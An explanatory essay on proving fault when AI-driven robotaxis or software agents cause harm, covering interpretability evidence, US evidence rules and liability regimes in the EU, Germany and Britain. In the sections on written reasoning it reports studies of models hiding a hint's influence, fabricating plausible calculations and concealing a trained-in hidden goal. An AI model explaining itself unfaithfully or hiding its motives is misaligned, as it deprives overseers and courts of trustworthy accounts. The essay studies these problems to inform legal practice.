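Input attribution measures how much each part of the input changed the output. The simplest version is a counterfactual replay of the scene without car A. If car B's score for stopping falls from 0.77 to 0.30, car A's presence added 0.47, so the network had registered it. If the network uses camera images, the expert can blur one patch at a time and draw a heat map of the patches that mattered. A bright patch over car A's front wheel shows that this area influenced the output, but not whether the network treated the wheel as a sign of movement.

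A probe tests whether the network's internal signals contain a particular fact. Each layer of the network turns a scene into a list of numbers, h. The expert collects many recorded scenes, labels each one (neighbour about to leave, or not) and trains a tiny classifier on the lists:

p = σ(w · h + b)

- p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the fact is true.
- w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training the probe sets both.
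- σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

If the probe works on scenes that were not in its training data, the signals contain the information, but the later layers may not use it.

To check that, the expert adds a multiple of w to h, which pushes the signal towards "about to leave", and lets the rest of the network run as before. If car B's forecast for car A jumps from 6% to 60%, the forecast depends on that signal. If it stays at 6%, the information was present in the network but had no effect on the forecast. The push must be modest, because a large one can put the network into a state that never occurs on the road.

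Circuit tracing tries to recover the whole chain from input to output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. The method has five steps:

1. Train a stand-in for the network out of "features", 30 million of them in this case. Few are active at any moment, and many match a concept that a person can name.
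2. Run one input through the stand-in, adding corrections wherever it departs from the original.
3. Work out which features raised or lowered which others, and drop the minor links.
4. Group similar features and name the groups.
5. Return to the original network, suppress a group, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

Claude correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram of its internal steps ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento. In car B, a similar chain might run from "front wheels turned" to "about to leave" to "stop", and A's expert would look for the link that failed.

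The easiest evidence to obtain is the model's own written reasoning. Some driving models write a sentence, such as "Keep reversing because the car on the right is parked," before they produce a path. Reading it requires no access to the network's weights, and jurors would understand it immediately, so it matters a great deal whether such sentences are true.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

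Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that write text and then plan a path. They kept the camera images fixed, edited the text, and measured how far the path moved. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. Any new wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

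The table shows results for three of the models on the same 349 recorded driving events. The two middle columns show how far the path moved, as a percentage of how far it moved when the cameras were blanked. The last column covers only scenes where the text named left or right.

| Model | Reason deleted | Reason rewritten to a different decision | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
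| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path went the stated way 89% of the time, and in 187 of 202 scenes on another dataset, but changing the stated decision barely redirected the car. Replacing the text with meaningless punctuation moved the path further than reversing its meaning did. The text and the path probably agree because both follow from the same scene and the same driving instruction. If AutoVLA had been driving car B, a log entry about a parked neighbour would match the reversing without having caused it.

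Alpamayo-1.5 had the opposite problem. Its path responded to the meaning of the text, though never by more than a fifth as much as it responded to blanking the cameras. But the stated direction predicted where the car went no better than chance. That result may be too harsh, because the researchers took the direction from the path's end point, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right would count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 m apart on the dataset where it scored 187 of 202, which suggests full turns, and those are much harder to misread.

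The researchers also erased the object named in the text, such as a stopped truck, from the video and reran three of the models. The new text never mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed roughly the same.

A company can't assume that its cars' explanations improve when their driving does. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after a round of training that rewarded accurate paths. An annotator judged whether the model's written reasons fitted the scene in 200 driving samples. The later version often planned a better path even where its reasons were no better, and sometimes where they were worse. The study is small, with one annotator and 200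 samples, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between path and explanation quality inconclusive.

A developer could instead build the system so that its stated reasons must affect what it does. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, froze a driving planner and trained a second model to write down facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. When they fed those facts to two learned components, they could detect no benefit. They then wrote a fixed rule that rejects any path contradicting a stated fact, so a person could look up the cause of every intervention.

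Company A would want such a record, though it shows only why the rule rejected a path, not why the planner proposed it. The record can also be wrong, because the fact-writing model missed about a third of the red lights in real images. On hard scenes, the rule raised the driving score by 2.4 points. It also scored 2.0 points above a control that changed the same frames without using any facts, but that margin could be due to chance. A simpler version of the rule, added to a stronger planner, cut the score on ordinary scenes from 90.2 to 88.2. So if A argues that a careful developer would have built an explainable system, B can reply that the explainable system drove slightly worse in that test.

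### Signals inside a driving network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a small planner that uses one camera, the car's recent motion and its intended route. They trained a second network to re-express the planner's internal signals as separate features, much as in circuit tracing.

They then edited images, for instance to change a traffic light or a stop sign, while holding the other inputs constant, and some features responded systematically. Turning individual features up or down changed the planned path predictably, by shifting it sideways, curving it or adding braking. This is close to what A needs, because it links something in the image to a feature and the feature to the driving.

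The study's most striking result is less useful in court. Groups of features matched the car's intended route with 98.3% accuracy without anyone labelling them, but the planner receives that route as an input, so its signals should contain it anyway. The study also varied the image, route and motion separately. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other two, so about two-thirds of the variation had nothing to do with the camera. An expert who probes a layer like this for "neighbour about to leave" could end up detecting car B's own speed instead.

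### Language models and software agents

There is more evidence about written reasoning for language models than for vehicles. It applies directly to software agents, such as one that deletes another company's files, but only by analogy to cars.

The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used this test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

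Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, over 41,832 runs, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A court therefore can't apply a general error rate for written reasoning to company B's agent. Someone would have to measure that agent, and the result would depend partly on the scoring method. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on one type of hint two of them agreed barely more often than chance.

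Many of these models write long private reasoning before a short visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had swayed the model. They diverged over the hint's influence in 55.4% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 19.6% to 94.7%. In Young's data, a keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. If A's files are gone and B produces its agent's summary of the clean-up, A should also ask for the agent's private reasoning.

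Even the private text can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out, and mentioned that a person had got 4 as the answer. The written steps looked like ordinary arithmetic, but the circuit diagram showed that the model had worked backwards from the 4. Because the next step was to multiply by 5, it divided 4 by 5 to get an intermediate value of 0.8. Suppressing the features involved moved the model away from 0.8, and changing the suggested answer changed the written calculation to match.

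Here an internal method caught a false explanation, but Lindsey and colleagues chose an example where they already had a good guess. As of March 2025, they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. That rate may have improved since. The method also takes as given which parts of the input the model attends to, so it could not show why Claude used the hint. In a car case, the whole dispute might be about that gap, if A wants to know why the network attended to a pedestrian and not to the car next to it.

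### Getting the evidence admitted

American federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other specialists have reviewed and published it, what its error rate is, and whether people in the field generally accept it. These factors are a guide, and a judge can admit evidence from a method that fails one of them.

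Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert evidence must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the text has stated that the party offering the evidence must show all this to be more likely than not. Arizona's rule is similar. New York courts still look mainly at whether a method is generally accepted, which would be harder to show for a new technique.

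Rule 702 covers experts who use AI tools but leaves a gap when no expert is involved. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In a robotaxi case, an officer might read out a reason displayed on car B's screen. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the ban on hearsay probably does not apply to a machine's output, so the displayed reason could reach the jury with no one to explain how little it may prove.

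The Committee responded with proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, which would have applied Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, many objecting that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, but in May 2026 it set the draft aside for further study. The committee above it also declined to act in June, according to the law firm Proskauer.

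Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version of the proposed rule is at least three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. LCJ, which advocates for corporate defendants, wrote *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* for a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed.

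Company A loses little by the delay, because it would call an expert anyway. The draft's explanatory note is still a good guide to what a judge might ask that expert. It suggests checking whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether the other side had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a process reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude those results unless validation studies show a low error rate.

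### One probe result, A against B

Suppose A's expert gets access to car B's software, release 10.4, and trains a probe to detect "neighbour about to leave" from the signals that feed the forecast. She tests it on 2,000 other encounters in which the software gave the neighbour about a 6% chance of moving off, as it did in the collision. The neighbour moved in 120 of them, and the probe flags 108 of those. It also flags 94 of the 1,880 cars that stayed put. On the recording of the collision, it flags car A two seconds before contact.

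She has tested the method on scenes with known outcomes, which is a good start on the *Daubert* questions. B's lawyer will ask whether the network contained the information or the probe computed it from raw details of the scene. To answer, she should train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If that version flags nearly as many departures, the original result is weak evidence of what car B's network had learned.

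The relevant error rate depends on what A is trying to prove. The probe flagged only 5% of the cars that stayed put, so a false alarm is an unlikely explanation for the flag on car A. B will prefer to cite the 94 of 202 flags (47%) that were wrong. That figure bears on whether B's software should have stopped whenever the signal was present, but it doesn't help B much even there. If one departure in ten ended in a $5,000 collision, stopping at every flag would have avoided about $54,000 of damage and caused 94 needless stops of a few seconds each.

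Peer review gives weaker support for probe evidence. Researchers have published on probes for years, but Gagvani and colleagues believed in October 2026 that they were the first to apply their related technique to end-to-end driving, and they used a small planner of their own. Nobody outside the case will have reviewed a probe of B's network. As for general acceptance, researchers use probes routinely and broadly agree that a successful probe shows that the network contains the information but does not show that the network uses it.

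A judge might therefore let the expert say that the network's signals contained a sign of car A's departure, but not that car B "knew" and carried on. To say more, she would need the intervention. If strengthening the signal leaves the forecast at 6%, she can say that the later layers did not use it.

The result would also help prove breach in a way the logs could not. The 6% forecast was accurate on average, so B's engineers would have found nothing wrong by counting outcomes. The probe splits the same encounters into 202 where the risk was 53% and 1,798 where it was under 1%. B's network treated the two groups alike although its own signals could separate them, and B could have discovered this before release with the same recordings and perhaps a few days' work. B can fairly answer that few developers do this, if that is true, and that a court should not demand research techniques of everyone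 at once, but this answer gets weaker each year that the tools are available.

### Does a claimant need the reasons?

Some lawyers think fault is impossible to show when nobody can explain why a network acted as it did. The opposing view is that courts have always judged human drivers without examining their brains. A driver who hits a stationary car is careless whatever he was thinking.

Courts have been wary of brain evidence. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a psychologist accused of health-care fraud offered a brain scan to show that he was telling the truth. A federal appeals court upheld the decision to exclude it, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory.

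The comparison with human drivers holds for breach when a court judges the driving itself, because a log and a traffic rule are enough to show it. The comparison is less convincing for causation. Jurors know from experience that a driver looking at a phone will miss a stop sign, so they can link the carelessness to the crash without scientific evidence. They have no such experience with neural networks, and would not guess that AutoVLA's reasons could match its path nearly nine times out of ten while their meaning hardly affected the path.

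Unlike a driver, however, a network can be run again on the same two seconds of input. If B still has an earlier release that stops, a counterfactual replay shows that a better version would have avoided the collision, and A does not need to explain why the network failed to stop. The explanation matters when there is no better version to run. A then has to persuade the court that the missing test would have exposed this particular flaw, and it helps to know what the flaw was. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often claimants will have no better version to run, which will happen less often when their opponents keep old releases.

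### Whoever holds the model picks the tool

A's expert needs little more than the ability to run car B's software to delete objects or read written reasons. Probes, interventions and circuit tracing require the weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing circuits, but it works only on models whose weights are public, and B's are a trade secret.

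B does not have this difficulty, and it can choose among methods that give different results. When Manalu and colleagues had a language model rewrite Alpamayo-R1's stated decision, the path moved 15% as much as it did when the cameras were blanked. The figure was 2% when they pasted in a decision from a different scene and 3% when they negated the decision with a fixed template. All three are reasonable tests of whether the text matters. An expert who wanted the text to look irrelevant could truthfully report only the 2% result.

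American rules make it easier to present interpretability results selectively, because a company can normally keep confidential the findings of consultants it hires for a lawsuit but does not call to testify. B could run ten interpretability tools and present only the most favorable result in court.

B may also have trained its system to give certain kinds of explanation. Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal and then penalised for mentioning it. The model kept its motive out of its answers, although the relevant features were active whenever it replied to a user. A developer can also shape explanations without meaning to hide anything. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving planner for reasons that fitted the scene and the path, and its consistency scores rose by 4% and 18% over two other training methods. They point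 out that a planner could give perfectly consistent reasons and still compute its path in some other way. Training for consistent explanations therefore makes them weaker evidence of what happened, so A should ask what B rewarded.

The best protection is a neutral expert who runs the tests on a secured copy of the weights, with both sides agreeing on the tools and the pass marks before anyone sees a result. Lindsey and colleagues similarly named their groups of features before measuring what suppressing them did. There is precedent for such access. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of DNA-matching software to show its source code to a defendant's experts under a confidentiality order. That was a murder case, where the argument for access is strongest. In civil cases a judge must keep the demands proportionate to the stakes, and few would order a developer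 to open its network over a $10,000 repair. If a judge did order it and B refused, the judge could treat the disputed fact as proved.

With software agents, B may not have the model either. If B's agent runs on a language model hosted by another company, B can hand over the prompts and outputs, but A would have to request the weights from that company, which is not a party to the lawsuit.

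## Rules that move or remove the burden of proving fault

Company A's difficulty so far has been proving that somebody at company B, or at B's developer, was careless. Some legal rules let a claimant prove less than that, and a few remove the need to prove carelessness altogether. These rules can help an injured pedestrian a lot, but they help A less because B can usually use the same rule against A, and because lawmakers wrote several of them to protect people rather than taxi fleets.

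### Letting the accident speak for itself

*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not show what had gone wrong inside, and the judges held that he did not need to, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses without carelessness. American courts traditionally require that the accident be a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, that its cause was under the defendant's exclusive control, and that the claimant did not contribute to it. In most states, jurors may then infer negligence but don't have to.

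A and B each had exclusive control of their own car, and the collision probably resulted from the movements of both. Courts have usually refused to apply res ipsa loquitur when two moving cars collide, because the crash suggests that somebody was careless without showing which driver it was.

There is an exception for claimants who face several defendants. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court allowed the inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him. A pedestrian caught between cars A and B might ask for the same treatment, though few courts have extended the case beyond medicine. Company A can't, because it would be one of the parties expected to explain the accident.

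A's best chance is to show that its own car was not at fault. If A's log showed that car A had been standing still for ten seconds, the evidence would implicate only B. In the car park, car A was moving and its corner hit car B's side, so A would need the log to show that pulling forward was reasonable.

Learned software also weakens the inference that somebody must have been careless, because even a thoroughly tested network makes occasional mistakes. Suppose a quarter of robotaxi companies test carelessly, and their cars cause 40 bumps for every million times they leave a parking stall, while the careful companies' cars cause 10. If every company's cars leave stalls equally often, the careless companies account for 57% of the bumps. But 10 of their 40 would have happened even with careful testing, so carelessness explains only about 43% of all bumps. On those figures, a bump alone would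 not prove negligence on the balance of probabilities, and a judge without such figures would have to guess.

American product law has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. A claimant can ask the jury to infer a defect without identifying it if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and if its sole cause was not something other than a defect present at the time of sale. The standard example is a new car whose brakes fail. The word "sole" makes this doctrine more favorable to A than *res ipsa*, because car A's own contribution would not necessarily defeat the claim.

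As in other product claims, A would need a seller to sue and would have to show that the flaw existed at the time of sale and was not introduced by a later update. The hardest question is whether car B malfunctioned at all. Its software estimated a 6% chance that car A would move off, a forecast that was right on average, and the car acted on it. A court could call that a malfunction only by deciding how well a driverless car should drive, which is the standard-of-care question again.

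Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed a different inference that suits fleets better. If a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators had a much higher failure rate than normal, every device in the group could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. Cars on release 10.4 resemble each other even more closely than pacemakers do, because they all run the same weights. If they hit departing neighbours five times as often as cars on the previous release did, a court could reasonably treat them all as defective. But only B has the fleet records that would show the higher collision rate.

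### Presumptions and disclosure

In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used invented accidents to examine how much an expert could establish if the defendant cooperated fully and handed over its documents, training data and logs. In one accident, a street-cleaning robot drives into a colourful pushchair parked in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern.

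The expert could find that the pushchair was missing from the robot's list of detected objects, and could check the raw sensor data and rule out jamming. The defendant would then have a case to answer, but other explanations would remain possible, such as the pushchair rolling towards the robot because nobody had put the brake on. The defendant might also show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light. In a second case, a delivery drone hits a child on landing. If the drone runs on a single end-to-end network, the researchers think it may be impossible to show clearly that any suspected cause led to the accident.

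This seems too pessimistic about the pushchair. The victim only has to show that a failure of the robot was more likely than a runaway pushchair, and the raw camera footage should show whether the pushchair rolled. One suggested cause would make a good negligence claim: the supplier had raised the confidence threshold for treating an object as an obstacle, because earlier versions left too many areas uncleaned. People chose that threshold, and their reasons should be on file. The argument about the end-to-end drone is more persuasive, though interpretability tools have improved since 2022. The paper also leaves out autonomous vehicles, on the expectation that insurance would cover them.

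The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May moved the date from 9 December). Several of its rules address problems that A has already faced.

Software counts as a product, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as its manufacturer, so B could not avoid liability by arguing that it never sold anything. B also could not rely on the defence that the flaw appeared after release if an update under its control introduced it. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the judge can require that evidence to be presented in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets.

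The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage.

A claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving defect or causation because of technical complexity can also rely on a presumption of either or both, after showing that each presumed fact is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

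None of this is available to A, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a robotaxi. A car with some private use is not excluded, so a man who drives his own car at weekends and rents it to a ride service on weekdays could probably claim if car B hit it.

If the directive did cover A, it would also cover B, and each would say that the other's car had obviously malfunctioned. Each could end up liable for the other's repairs, with a reduction only for the injured party's own fault, so carelessness would matter again. The developers can also end up in the same dispute. Suppose the collision breaks the wrist of a passenger in car A, and both cars were defective. She can claim her whole loss from either developer, because a third party's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes her. The developer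 that pays can then seek a share from the other under national law, but without the passenger's legal advantages.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission also proposed in 2022, would have helped A more. According to a draft text from the Council of the European Union (2024), it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. It would have covered companies' losses as well as people's. A would still have had to prove that B breached its duty of care, but the court could then have presumed that the breach led to car B's behaviour, a link that A otherwise has to prove with replays. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

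California's much narrower AB 316, now the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was thinking of chatbots that coax children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents. The law firm Baker Botts gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

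If cars A and B had collided in San Francisco, AB 316 would have stopped B from arguing that it owes nothing because the car acted on its own. B could still have argued that it tested the car as carefully as anyone could, which denies the breach that A has to prove in any case. Defendants can also still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. The UK Taskforce thought an English court would very probably reject the "autonomous act" defence even without a statute, so AB 316 may mostly save claimants from having to argue a point they would have won.

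### Each company pays for the other's car

Making each company strictly liable for the damage its car causes would remove the need to prove fault, but when both cars cause a collision, the companies would swap losses. With the repair bills from the earlier example, A would owe B $30,000 and B would owe A $10,000, so A would pay B a net $20,000. A would also pay $10,000 to repair its own car, so its total loss would be $30,000 and B's would be $10,000. The result would be the same whether car A, car B, or both drove badly.

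When both sides have equal repair bills, strict liability gives the same result as no liability, because their payments to each other cancel. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) presents an economic model of this problem. If two people each lose $25,000 in a crash, society loses $50,000, but under strict liability each bears only $25,000, as they would if no one could sue. They therefore buy too little safety and travel too many miles. Shavell finds that strict liability for manufacturers has the same weakness, because manufacturers pass the cost on through a charge for each mile.

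Shavell's solution is for each side to bear its own loss and pay damages to the state equal to the other side's loss. With the repair bills above, A would lose $10,000 and pay $30,000, and B would lose $30,000 and pay $10,000. Each would bear $40,000, the full cost of the crash. Waymo was in roughly this position in Phoenix without any new law, because it owned both cars.

The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner calls Shavell's idea "outlandish" as a practical proposal. In *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he points out that if Shavell is right, liability law has gone in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years by having one party compensate another. Shavell's arithmetic is sound for two similar vehicles, but his rule would give A and B a shared reason to hide a collision, since each would pay more if the state found out. Under ordinary liability, at least one side usually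 gains by disclosing it.

Other proposals would replace lawsuits altogether. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* compares a new scheme of manufacturer responsibility with workers' compensation, under which injured workers give up most rights to sue their employer in exchange for reliable payment. That trade is attractive to someone hurt by a machine but offers less to two manufacturers, since each would be both payer and claimant.

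### Germany divides the loss

German law has made vehicle keepers liable without fault for more than a century. Under section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act*, the keeper, meaning the person or company that runs the vehicle, pays for damage that arises during its operation, unless force majeure caused the accident. For autonomous driving the Act doubles the limits on liability, to €2 million for property and €10 million for death and injury.

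Section 17 divides the loss between the two keepers according to the circumstances, especially which vehicle mainly caused it. Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, a German doctoral thesis on self-driving vehicles, explains that courts weigh each vehicle's "operating danger". A vehicle's weight, a technical defect or a risky manoeuvre can increase its share, but only if that feature demonstrably affected the crash. If neither keeper can prove anything against the other, each bears half of the loss.

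For A and B, half of the total is $20,000, so A pays B $10,000. If a court put 60% of the total on A, A would pay B $14,000, the same as under pure comparative fault. The two rules differ when nobody can prove anything. Under a fault rule, A then pays only for its own $10,000 repair, whereas in Germany it also owes B $10,000. In that case A, whose repair is cheaper, would prefer the fault rule, and B would prefer the German one.

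Schwartz argues that software cannot be negligent, because German civil law reserves fault for people. But the Act requires autonomous vehicles to be able to obey traffic rules, so a driving error can still increase the keeper's share. The evidence is also easier to obtain, because A would not have to find a careless engineer at B. Aligned logs showing that car B kept reversing towards a car that was pulling out might be enough.

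A keeper can avoid liability entirely by proving that the accident was unavoidable. The courts ask what an ideal driver would have done, one who notices every visible sign of danger and avoids getting into such situations. An ideal driver in either car would have waited, so the defence would probably fail for both companies. A keeper also loses this defence if a malfunction caused the accident. Schwartz says that whether the driving itself counts as a malfunction depends on what the law should expect of the vehicle. He acknowledges that both the division of the loss and the defence depend on criteria that resemble fault.

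Some German writers would avoid that inquiry by assigning every self-driving car a higher or lower operating danger than a car with a human driver. Schwartz rejects both versions because a general tendency does not show what caused a particular crash. Under his reasoning, B also could not reduce its share by pointing to its fleet's good record over millions of miles.

### Britain makes the insurer pay first

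Under the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer of an automated vehicle must pay for an accident that the vehicle caused, or partly caused, while driving itself in a public place. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. As the Act stood in April 2024, it covered vehicles that ministers had officially listed. The insurer does not have to pay for damage to the automated vehicle itself, so A's owner would claim for the bent corner from B's insurer, and B's owner would claim from A's insurer.

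The Act reduces the payment under the ordinary law of contributory negligence if the victim partly caused the accident. That law compares the two sides' fault, and software cannot be at fault, so the Act treats the automated vehicle's behaviour as the fault of whoever has to pay. This works well when the victim is, for example, a careless cyclist.

The rule works less well when the victim owns another machine. In A's claim, the wording makes car B's behaviour the fault of B's insurer but does not mention car A's behaviour. On a literal reading, B's insurer could reduce the payment only by proving that someone at company A was careless. A's insurer would have the same difficulty with B's claim, so each insurer would pay the other company's whole loss, leaving A's insurer $20,000 worse off than B's. A judge would probably try to avoid that result by treating car A's behaviour as A's own fault.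 The insurers would then argue over which car drove worse.

After paying A, B's insurer can recover from anyone else who would have been liable to A, such as the developer of car B's software. The developer owes the insurer only what it would have owed A, and A could not have used Britain's strict product liability law because a robotaxi is business property. So the insurer must prove that the developer was negligent. The Act moves that burden from the victim to an insurer, which can better afford experts and may see the same flaw in many claims.

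Insurers may not try to recover what they pay from the manufacturer. In *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, Pütz, Murphy and colleagues found barriers in the German scheme that keep costs with the vehicle's owner instead of its manufacturer. Shifting those costs depends heavily on subrogation, in which an insurer that has paid a claim takes over its customer's right to sue. Fernández Llorca and colleagues likewise expect that a strictly liable operator would pursue the supplier, so someone would still have to prove a defect or fault. For a $10,000 repair, an insurer may decide that it is cheaper to raise B's premium than to sue.

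The United States has no federal equivalent of either scheme. Greenberg Traurig reports that the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to submit detailed "safety cases" to the regulator but would not create new liability rules. The bill was still in committee in May. The safety cases could help A if a court ordered B to produce them, because they should show which hazards B had considered.

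### Agreeing before the crash

A and B can change the rule between them without legislation by agreeing in advance not to sue each other. Such agreements are already used in spaceflight. Since 1988, American law has required the parties to a licensed commercial launch, including customers and contractors, to waive claims against each other, so each bears its own losses even if another party was careless. The countries that run the International Space Station signed a similar waiver in 1998, with an exception for wilful misconduct.

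Under such a waiver, A would pay its own $10,000 and B its own $30,000. B would give up the $14,000 it could win if a court put 60% of the blame on A. But if B had to spend $20,000 on experts to win that money, the waiver would leave B $6,000 better off. If B's cars regularly cost more to repair than A's, A could pay B a fixed sum each year to make up the difference.

The waiver would have to include each company's developers and insurers, or B could sue the firm that wrote A's software, and that firm could seek reimbursement from A. It would not bind passengers or pedestrians, who never signed it. Everyone involved in a launch has a contract with at least one of the others, but a new robotaxi company could start operating in Phoenix without any such contract. A city or state could make joining the waiver a condition of the permit.

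For decades, British motor insurers had "knock for knock" agreements, under which each insurer paid for damage to its own customers' cars, regardless of who was to blame, and did not pursue the other. Most insurers eventually dropped them, partly because those with careful customers did not want to subsidise the rest. Operators of autonomous fleets with very different crash rates would have the same disagreement.

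Arbitration still decides who was at fault, but at lower cost. Many American insurers have agreed to send disputes over car damage to Arbitration Forums, a non-profit body. Its arbitrators usually decide from the documents, and their decisions are binding. A and B could send it both cars' aligned logs. They could also agree beforehand which records each must keep and which earlier release to use in a replay, so neither would need to see the other's weights. The drawback is that arbitration is private and, like a settlement, would leave no public explanation for other developers to learn from.

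Ontario goes further and gives its insurers a list of rules that assign fault by type of collision. A car that is backing up is generally entirely at fault. If that rule applied in the car park, B would bear all the blame, without any inquiry into what either network had predicted. This would be quick, but unfair to B if car A had pulled out with no time for anyone to react. Fleets with detailed logs could write a more precise rule, for example that whichever car started moving later is at fault, provided the other had been moving for at least one second.

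### The case for keeping fault

The strongest reason to keep fault is that it affects the decisions companies make before a crash. Suppose B can buy a $500,000 fix that would prevent 15 collisions a year with other fleets. Each collision costs B $30,000 and the other company $10,000. The fix would save B and the other companies a total of $600,000 a year, so a careful company would buy it, but whether B has a financial reason to do so depends on the liability rule.

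| Rule | Cost to B per collision | B's yearly saving from the fix | Worth buying for B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company bears its own loss | $30,000 | $450,000 | No |
| Each pays the other's whole loss | $10,000 | $150,000 | No |
| Germany, if neither side proves anything | $20,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Fault, if the other company was careful and can prove that B was not | $40,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
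| Shavell's payments to the state | $40,000 | $600,000 | Yes |

The table covers only property damage between fleets. A collision that might also hurt a pedestrian gives B further reasons to buy the fix.

Shavell agrees that a fault rule would produce the right level of safety in his model, because manufacturers would meet the required standard to avoid paying. But he argues that it would leave too much traffic on the road, since a company that meets the standard pays nothing towards others' losses, however many miles its cars drive. Wagner likewise reports the textbook view that fault and strict liability both encourage care, but only strict liability also discourages excessive activity. For robotaxis, a charge per mile could address the extra traffic without changing who pays for minor damage.

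The "yes" in the fourth row holds only if claimants can prove that B skipped the fix. If they never can, a fault rule gives the same result as the first row, and B keeps its $500,000. Without usable logs, a fault rule therefore has nearly the same effect as a waiver the parties never agreed to. This is a reason to require logs, disclosure and preserved software versions, which cost far less than the crashes in the example.

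The other reason is fairness to the careful party. Suppose the logs show that car A set off when the way was clear, and that car B then reversed into its path too fast for anyone to react. Under a fault rule, A recovers its $10,000 loss. If each company pays the other's whole loss, A pays B a net $20,000, because the collision would not have happened if car A had stayed in its stall. Few people would accept that result from a court, and A's insurer would have to charge A for it even though A did nothing wrong. Under German law, A can avoid liability by proving that even an ideal driver could not have avoided the accident, or the court can decide that car B's driving so outweighed car A's operating danger that A owes nothing.

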